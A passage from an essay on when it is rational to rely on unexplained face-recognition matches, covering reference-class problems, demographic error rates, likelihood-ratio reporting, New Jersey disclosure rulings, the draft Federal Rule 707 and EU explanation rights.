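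Some philosophers would object that statistics of this kind cannot justify a verdict against an individual, however good the odds. In an example by L. Jonathan Cohen, 1,000 people watch a rodeo but only 499 have paid. A random spectator is more likely than not to have got in without paying (50.1 percent), but it seems wrong to hold him liable. In *Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge* (2012), David Enoch, Levi Spectre and Talia Fisher suggest that this evidence is insensitive, meaning that the figures would have been the same if that spectator had paid.

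A face match is different when the police already have a suspect. If the picture showed somebody else, the suspect would almost certainly have received a low score. A database search as a whole is much less sensitive, because if the culprit were not in the database, the police would still get about ten names and might find one of them convincing. This is another reason to treat a candidate from a search differently from a suspect whom the police found by other means.

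Whether it is rational to rely on a match depends on what it will be used for. Odds of one to ten are far too low to justify an arrest, but they are good enough to justify spending an hour finding out where each candidate was that day.

### Whose error rate?

The other premise of the reliabilist argument is that the matcher has a known low error rate in the conditions of this case. This premise is usually the harder one to establish, because of the reference class problem. A comparison might involve a man in his fifties, a casino camera, a face turned 30 degrees and a stored picture several months old, and each of these may affect the error rate.

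The logician John Venn introduced this difficulty in the 19th century, and Hans Reichenbach later named it. Franklin illustrates it with the sentencing of Charles Shonubi, whom officers had caught smuggling heroin through a New York airport. To estimate how much he had carried on seven earlier trips, the court used the average amounts found on other Nigerian smugglers at that airport. But Shonubi also collected tolls on the George Washington Bridge, and the difficulty is to justify using the average for those smugglers rather than the average for toll collectors.

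Reliabilists have the same problem in their general theory. Earl Conee and Richard Feldman (1998) called it the generality problem. A single belief comes from many processes, such as seeing, seeing in poor light, and seeing a stranger in poor light. Their reliability may differ greatly, so a reliabilist has to say which of them counts.

Many philosophers think there is no principled way to choose a reference class. Franklin is more optimistic because he measures relevance by covariance, which applies here too. A condition matters if the error rate changes with it. An expert can probably ignore the colour of a man's tie, but not the angle of his head, which made a large difference in NIST's border tests.

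Franklin's rule still requires data, and narrower classes have less of it. If testers compare n independent different-person pairs and see no false match, they can be 95 percent confident that the false match rate is below about 3 ÷ n. To support a claim that the rate is below one in a million, they need about 3 million pairs without an error. If only 200 pairs resemble the case in quality, angle and age, a perfect result shows only that the rate is probably below 1.5 percent. A rate just under that limit would produce almost 150,000 false candidates in a search of 10 million records. Pairs that reuse the same faces aren't independent, so the uncertainty is greater when testers include them.

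The Netherlands Forensic Institute's experts build a test for each case. For a face comparison, Durán and colleagues collect pictures of known people with lighting, angle and resolution similar to those in the case. They then compare how often same-person and different-person pairs produce the score they got in the case. For voices, they collect recordings of known speakers made in similar conditions to those in the case and divide them into two sets. They use one set to learn how to convert scores into likelihood ratios, and the other to check whether the ratios are about right.

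The expert must still judge which conditions matter. If the voices in a case are clearly female and the expert uses recordings of men and women together, the ratio will be based on the wrong comparison group. Overlooking a condition can make the evidence seem stronger or weaker than it is, and nobody can detect the mistake from the final number alone. Because the expert chooses what to compare the matcher's score with, a court can ask the expert to explain that choice, even when nobody can explain the score.

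### The same threshold for different people

Demographic differences are a case of the reference class problem that has political consequences. In 2019, NIST published a large study of them by Patrick Grother, Mei Ngan and Kayee Hanaoka. At a fixed threshold, many algorithms' false match rates differed between countries of birth by a factor of ten, and sometimes by more than a hundred. The rates were highest for people from East Asia and from West and East Africa, lowest for people from Eastern Europe, and usually higher for women than for men. Some algorithms from Chinese developers had low rates for East Asian faces, which suggests that the training photographs cause much of the difference.

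According to Grother's more recent figures, searching a million young men born in Poland for another Polish man would produce about 42 false candidates, while the same search among young men born in Ghana would produce about 645. So the premise that the matcher has a low error rate might be true enough for one man and false for another, even with the same software and threshold.

People's accuracy at matching faces also varies by demographic group. Nagel reports that people are generally more accurate with faces of their own ethnicity, and that they improve with faces of other ethnicities as they meet more people from those groups. Adults are also better with faces of their own age. An officer who distrusts a matcher because of its demographic errors and compares the faces himself may have larger demographic errors, which nobody has measured. A matcher's error rates for a group can also be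 used to correct a likelihood ratio, but it is hard to correct an officer's impression in the same way.

The expert should choose the comparison group by asking who else could be in the picture. If a still clearly shows a young woman, the rate should come from pairs of young women. An overall rate that includes men would make a match look like stronger evidence than it is.

Relatives are harder to deal with, because most tests contain very few of them. Face matchers can hardly tell identical twins apart, and brothers look more alike than strangers do. Suppose a matcher accepts one in a million pairs of strangers and one in a hundred pairs of brothers. These figures are invented, but the gap between them is realistic. A match is then very strong evidence that the picture doesn't show a random stranger, because a match is up to a million times as likely if it shows the suspect. But a match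 is at most 100 times as likely if the picture shows the suspect as it is if the picture shows his brother. A search can also find an innocent man because his brother, who is not in the database, committed the crime. Fingerprints are much better here, since even identical twins have different ones.

### Conditions for relying on a match

It can be rational to act on a match that nobody can explain if five conditions hold. How strictly they should apply depends on what happens to someone if the match is wrong.

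1. **Similar cases.** Testers have tried this version of the matcher on samples of similar quality, from similar people, and on enough of them to support the claimed error rate. If a lookalike or relative is a serious possibility, the tests include such pairs.
2. **Calibration.** Somebody has converted the score into a likelihood ratio and checked the conversion on other pairs. A ratio of 1,000 should turn up a thousand times as often for same-person pairs as for different-person pairs.
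3. **No better alternative.** The matcher is more accurate than any other method available in time, including a combination of the matcher and a trained person.
4. **Independent evidence.** Something other than resemblance connects the person with the event. The larger the database, the stronger this evidence has to be.
5. **A way to challenge it.** The person can obtain the pictures, the settings, the list of candidates and the test results, and can have someone else repeat the comparison.

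An automatic border gate comes close to meeting all five conditions. Its cameras and the passport photographs are much like those in NIST's tests, and its threshold is based on a measured error rate. Most officers would match faces less accurately. The traveller's passport is separate evidence of identity, and anyone the gate wrongly rejects can go to an officer at a desk. Nobody therefore needs an explanation of which facial features matched.

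Jager had almost none of this in Reno. He had no test result or likelihood ratio, the driver's licenses were evidence against the match, and Killinger had nothing to examine. A fingerprint check was a better method, but it came only after the arrest.

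## What do courts and regulators accept in place of reasons?

The law lets defendants contest the evidence against them because they can spend years in prison if it is wrong, whereas a traveller wrongly rejected by a border gate loses a few minutes. Defendants usually contest evidence by denying a claim it rests on, such as a fingerprint examiner's claim that a ridge forks in both prints, but a score alone contains no such claim for them to deny.

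A defence lawyer can still ask how often the software gives strangers such a score, whether anyone tested it on pictures this poor, and what the police did with the result. Instead of reasons, courts and regulators mostly accept answers to these questions.

### "Strong support"

Many forensic scientists report the strength of a match as a likelihood ratio. Few jurors have ever used one, so laboratories often translate the number into a phrase from a fixed scale. The table compares a 2015 scale from the European Network of Forensic Science Institutes (ENFSI) with a 2018 scale from SWGDAM, a group that advises American DNA laboratories.

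| Likelihood ratio | ENFSI | SWGDAM |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 10 | Weak support | Limited support |
| 10 to 100 | Moderate support | Limited support |
| 100 to 1,000 | Moderately strong support | Moderate support |
| 1,000 to 10,000 | Strong support | Moderate support |
| 10,000 to 1,000,000 | Very strong support | Strong support |
| Above 1,000,000 | Extremely strong support | Very strong support |

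A ratio of 2,000 is therefore "strong support" on one scale and "moderate support" on the other. A juror can learn from either phrase which way the evidence points and roughly how strongly, but not how likely it is that the samples come from one person. In the earlier example of a driver picked out of a million, a ratio of 2,000 left the odds at about 1 to 500, so an expert could truthfully report "strong support" for a match that is almost certainly wrong. The Netherlands Forensic Institute uses safer wording, reporting that the findings are "much more probable" if one stated hypothesis is true than if another is. The jury then at least knows what the alternative was, and a lawyer can ask why it was a stranger and not the defendant's brother.

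Phrases are also hard to combine. On the European scale, a finding with a ratio of 12 and a finding with a ratio of 90 are both "moderate support". Two independent findings with ratios of 12 multiply to 144, which is "moderately strong support", while two with ratios of 90 multiply to 8,100, which is "strong support". A juror who hears only "moderate support" twice can't tell these cases apart.

Kristy Martire and colleagues tested how people respond to phrases and numbers in *The expression and interpretation of uncertain forensic science evidence* (2013). In two experiments with about 900 people, both formats changed beliefs by roughly similar amounts, and by much less than the arithmetic required. But people told that the evidence weakly supported guilt tended to become less convinced of it, especially when told in words. They may have taken "weak support" to mean that the prosecution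 had nothing better.

An expert can also use a phrase without disclosing the calculation behind it, as happened in the English Court of Appeal case *R v T* (2010). A footwear expert had told a murder trial that there was moderate scientific support for the view that the defendant's trainers had left the marks at the scene. He based this on a ratio of 100, which he got by multiplying 5 for the pattern of the sole, 10 for its size, 2 for wear and 1 for damage, but his report did not include these numbers. The court quashed the conviction. It objected both to the undisclosed calculation and to calculating any ratio from such uncertain data. Many forensic statisticians rejected the second objection, because an expert who avoids numbers still relies on some impression of how common the shoes are.

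The first objection seems right. If the defence had seen the four numbers, it could have argued that more than one shoe in five had the pattern. A face matcher's ratio has no such parts, because it comes from a single score. The defence can dispute the set of comparison pictures used to turn that score into a ratio, but to do so it needs to know about the search.

### Thirteen requests

In November 2019, a man robbed a shop in West New York, New Jersey. A state intelligence centre ran a face search on a still from the shop's camera and found no match. Detectives then sent the footage to the New York City police, where a detective chose another still, searched again and offered Francisco Arteaga as a "possible match". A shop employee and the manager each picked him from a photo array. The prosecutors planned to use only these two identifications at trial, so the trial judge ruled that Arteaga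 had no right to further details of the search.

The New Jersey Appellate Division reversed this in *State of New Jersey v. Francisco Arteaga* (2023). It would not exclude the identifications, but it held that Arteaga could not have a fair trial without the means to test the software's reliability. If the search had produced the wrong man, the robber's picture was not in the array and the witnesses could not have picked it. A weakness in the search could therefore weaken their testimony, even if the jurors never heard about the search.

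Arteaga's lawyers had asked for thirteen items. The prosecutors had already supplied two, covering the matched photograph and the top ten candidates with their scores, and the court ordered them to supply the other eleven. Most of the eleven concerned the software's record or the conduct of the police, such as the error rates, the NIST results, the edits to the picture, the size of the database and the analyst's training.

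The third item, the measurements or "nodal points" that the software used and the weight of each, was closest to a request for reasons. The court understood face recognition as a comparison of such points, the "peaks and valleys" of a face, and cited a law journal note from 2013, a year before DeepFace appeared. Nobody could supply such a list for a matcher like FaceNet. The source code, the second item, would not help much either, because what the network has learned is in its parameters.

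In the end, Arteaga gained little. According to Route Fifty's *A hollow victory in fight to bring transparency* (2024), prosecutors then said they could not supply the details, largely because the match was made in another state. Arteaga had spent nearly four years in custody awaiting trial.

In June 2026 the New Jersey Supreme Court reconsidered the list in *State v. Tybear Miles*. Police investigating a murder had searched with the Instagram picture of a man whom an informant knew as "Fat Daddy". The defence received four pages of results, apparently from two searches. Miles ranked eighth out of ten in one, and five different pictures of him took the first five places in the other. The state police had no record of any request, and the public defender's office told the court that it was very unclear where the results had come from. Knowing which program and database had produced each set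 of results would help Miles more than an explanation of either score.

The court unanimously rejected the thirteen items as a checklist for every case. It ordered the prosecutors to identify the software, its version, its performance, the database and the operator. They also had to disclose how the police had used the software, including the picture they searched with, any edits to it and the candidates the search returned. The court added that a fair trial will require at least this basic information in most cases. To get the source code or other trade secrets, a defendant must first show a "particularized need", and Miles's lawyer had conceded that he didn't know whether the code would help.

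The court left both categories open, but its examples cover every item on Arteaga's list except the source code and the nodal points. New Jersey defendants can therefore expect to learn what the police did and how well the software performs, but not why two faces matched. That is probably the right priority, since most of the known wrongful arrests involved failures that such records would reveal.

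The ruling binds only New Jersey. *In New Jersey, Fair Trials Demand Facial Recognition Disclosure* (Lesley, 2026), written on behalf of a privacy group that had filed a brief in the case, welcomes the ruling and asks about people outside the state. Disclosure also comes only after the police have charged somebody, which is too late to prevent a wrongful arrest.

### A federal rule that is still a draft

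Under Rule 702 of the US Federal Rules of Evidence, an expert may testify only if the judge finds that the expert's methods are reliable and reliably applied. An expert who relies on a matcher must therefore defend the matcher's reliability too. But the witness may instead be a police officer who doesn't know how the software works. In an abstract reproduced in Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law’s AI Problem* (2026), the law professor Jeffrey Bellin points out that no rule squarely prevents an officer from testifying that ChatGPT concluded that the defendant was the perpetrator.

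A proposed Rule 707 would close this gap by applying the same standards to a machine's output when no expert presents it. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) gives the example of face recognition output presented by a witness who merely "pressed the button". Under its revised draft of May 2026, whoever offers the output would have to show that it will help the jury, rests on sufficient data, and comes from reliable methods reliably applied to the case. This would ordinarily require an expert, but a judge could accept other proof in exceptional circumstances.

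Under the committee's draft note, if nobody can explain how a system reached a result, the judge should usually find that it has not been shown to be reliable. But an expert can overcome this by describing how the system was trained and showing, for example with validation studies, that it has a low error rate. An expert on FaceNet could do both without knowing why any two faces scored 0.96. Under the note, judges should also ask whether the tests resembled the case at hand and whether the training data represented the relevant population. Both are among the things that make it rational to rely on an unexplained match.

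Rule 707 is not law and may never be. The committee published a first version for comment in August 2025. Critics objected that it might cover routine evidence such as location data, and that poorer litigants could not afford the experts, according to National Law Review's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. In May 2026 the committee revised the draft but recommended no action. That month, Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that any version was more than three years from taking effect. In June the parent committee sent the rule back for more study. At a hearing on October 15, invited experts struggled to distinguish "AI-generated" conclusions from ordinary uses of software (Baker Botts, *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes*, 2026). By November 3, officials were slowly moving toward shelving the project (Overley, *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking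 Rut As Attys, Judges Protest*, 2026).

Bellin proposes a "hearsay solution". Hearsay is a statement made outside court and offered as proof of what it asserts. Courts generally exclude it because nobody can cross-examine the speaker. The committee thinks the hearsay rule probably doesn't apply to machines, since a program can't be cross-examined. But that seems a better reason to be cautious about a program's output than to exempt it from the rule.

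Neither approach would have helped Arteaga or Miles much. In both cases, the prosecutors planned to rely on people who had identified the defendant and to leave the match out of the trial. A rule about evidence offered at trial does not cover a search that police used only to decide whom to investigate.

### A right to an explanation

European law comes closer to requiring reasons. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), organisations that make certain automated decisions about people must give them "meaningful information about the logic involved". Lawyers disagreed for years about whether this meant a general description of the system or an explanation of each individual decision.

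A mobile phone company refused a customer a contract costing 10 euros a month because an automated check had rated her credit as too poor. In February 2025, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, the EU Court of Justice held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to produce her result from her data. Neither a complicated formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough, because she could not be expected to understand them. It might be enough to tell her how far different data about her would have changed the result. If the company believed an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data, it had to show the information to a court or regulator, which would decide how much she could see.

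This standard requires an explanation to be intelligible, and the words "actually applied" require it to be faithful. The standard suits credit scores, because a sentence such as "with 200 euros more income, you would have passed" refers to a figure that the program used. A face matcher uses no such figures. Its operator could edit a photograph and report that a wider nose would have lowered the score, but the person in the photograph could do little with that. Running the matcher again on a better photograph of the same person would be more useful. If a clear frontal picture scores far below the threshold, the match probably depended on the poor quality of the first photograph.

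The right to an explanation applies only to decisions made without meaningful human involvement, so a company may argue that it is exempt because a guard looked at the faces. The court weakened this argument in 2023, when it held in the *SCHUFA* case that a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if lenders rely on it heavily. Police work comes under a separate directive, whose right of access doesn't mention the logic involved. If Killinger had been stopped in Vienna, the right to an explanation might have applied to the casino, but it would not have applied to the police.

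The EU's AI Act adds duties for "high-risk" systems, including those that identify people at a distance. Systems that only verify a claimed identity, such as a phone's face unlock, are excluded from this category. Three of the Act's articles relate to giving reasons.

| Article | What it requires | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | Instructions that help the user interpret the output, with accuracy figures and known risks | Postponed to December 2, 2027 |
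| 14 | Human oversight, with two people confirming each identification | Postponed to December 2, 2027 |
| 86 | An explanation, on request, of the system's role and the main elements of the decision | Outside the postponed sections, but of doubtful use before then |

Article 13 is written for the organisation that uses the matcher rather than the person it picks out. It would have given Killinger nothing, but the Peppermill's managers would have had figures to check their impressions against.

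Under Article 14 of the EU AI Act, nobody may act on an identification until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. EU or national law can waive this requirement for police and border agencies where lawmakers consider it disproportionate, although mistakes by these agencies can lead to people being wrongly detained. The two confirmations may also not be fully independent, because the article does not require either person to compare the faces before seeing the matcher's result.

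Article 86 may turn out to be the most useful of the three because it concerns the whole decision. Under it, the police who arrested Robert Williams would have had to explain that an analyst had picked him from ninth place on a list. That explanation is easier to give than an account of an embedding, and Williams could have used it immediately.

The postponement comes from an amendment called the Digital Omnibus, which took effect on July 27, 2026. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains that the amendment delays Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III, partly because technical standards were late. Articles 13 and 14 are in those sections. Article 86 is in a later chapter, and its original starting date was August 2, 2026. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the article that defines them is in Section 1, so a company could argue that nobody can use the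 Article 86 right until December 2027.

According to Legal 500, a high-risk system already on the market before the new date generally falls under the Act only if its design later changes significantly, although separate rules apply to public authorities. A private casino could therefore keep using an old matcher for years without falling under the Act.

Other parts of the Act already apply. Since February 2025, it has banned companies from building face databases by untargeted scraping of pictures. Since August 2026, people must be told when a system reads their emotions or categorizes them by their biometric data, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Neither rule gives people a right to know why a system matched them.

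### Demanding explanations or demanding data

Because legislators are slow, some scholars would rather leave the matter to judges. In *The Judicial Demand for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Deeks argued that judges should demand explanations of algorithms and decide case by case what each setting requires. This would give developers a reason to build explainable systems and give the public some say in what counts as an explanation. She acknowledges that explanations can be expensive, reveal trade secrets and reduce accuracy.

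Deeks uses "explanation" broadly, to include accounts of a system's reasoning as well as descriptions of its training data, its performance on new cases and audits of its results. By that definition, New Jersey's judges are doing roughly what she hoped. They began with a DNA program in 2021, extended the principle to face searches in *Arteaga* and limited it in *Miles*. But almost everything they have demanded concerns records and performance. They have also been slow. The ruling in *Miles* came five years after the shooting, time in which a matcher can go through many versions, and it settled only what prosecutors had to hand over before trial.

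Grant and Wischik (2020), in *Show Us the Data*, doubt that the law can deliver explanations at all. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A machine-learned result comes from the data that trained the machine, so nobody can explain it from the source code alone.
2. A person who is suing a company will not trust its explanation, and will demand proof that the explanation is true.
3. The proof requires the training data in detail, because generalisations about them will not settle the dispute.
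4. The data concern other people, whose privacy the law also protects.
5. So the law cannot guarantee both privacy and explanation.

The fourth step is especially hard to avoid with faces. A bank can remove the names from its loan records, but a photograph of a face identifies the person in it, and blurring the face would remove what the network learned from. Grant and Wischik expect companies to propose private inspection by a judge, but doubt it will work. The Court of Justice has since chosen a similar approach, in which a court or regulator sees the protected information and weighs the interests in each case.

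The third step is the weakest for matchers. The training photographs might show that a network was trained on few faces like the defendant's, or that a supposedly independent test reused pictures from training. But they would not show why the network gave one pair a score of 0.96, because every training photograph had a small effect on the parameters. An expert can also check many claims about a matcher without the training photographs, by running it on edited photographs or on pictures of volunteers taken in conditions like those of the case.

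To do this, the defence needs a working copy of the version the police used, or supervised access to one. None of Arteaga's thirteen requests was for either. Providing one would not reveal any stranger's photograph, and a judge could protect the vendor's secrets with a confidentiality order, as New Jersey's judges did in the DNA case.
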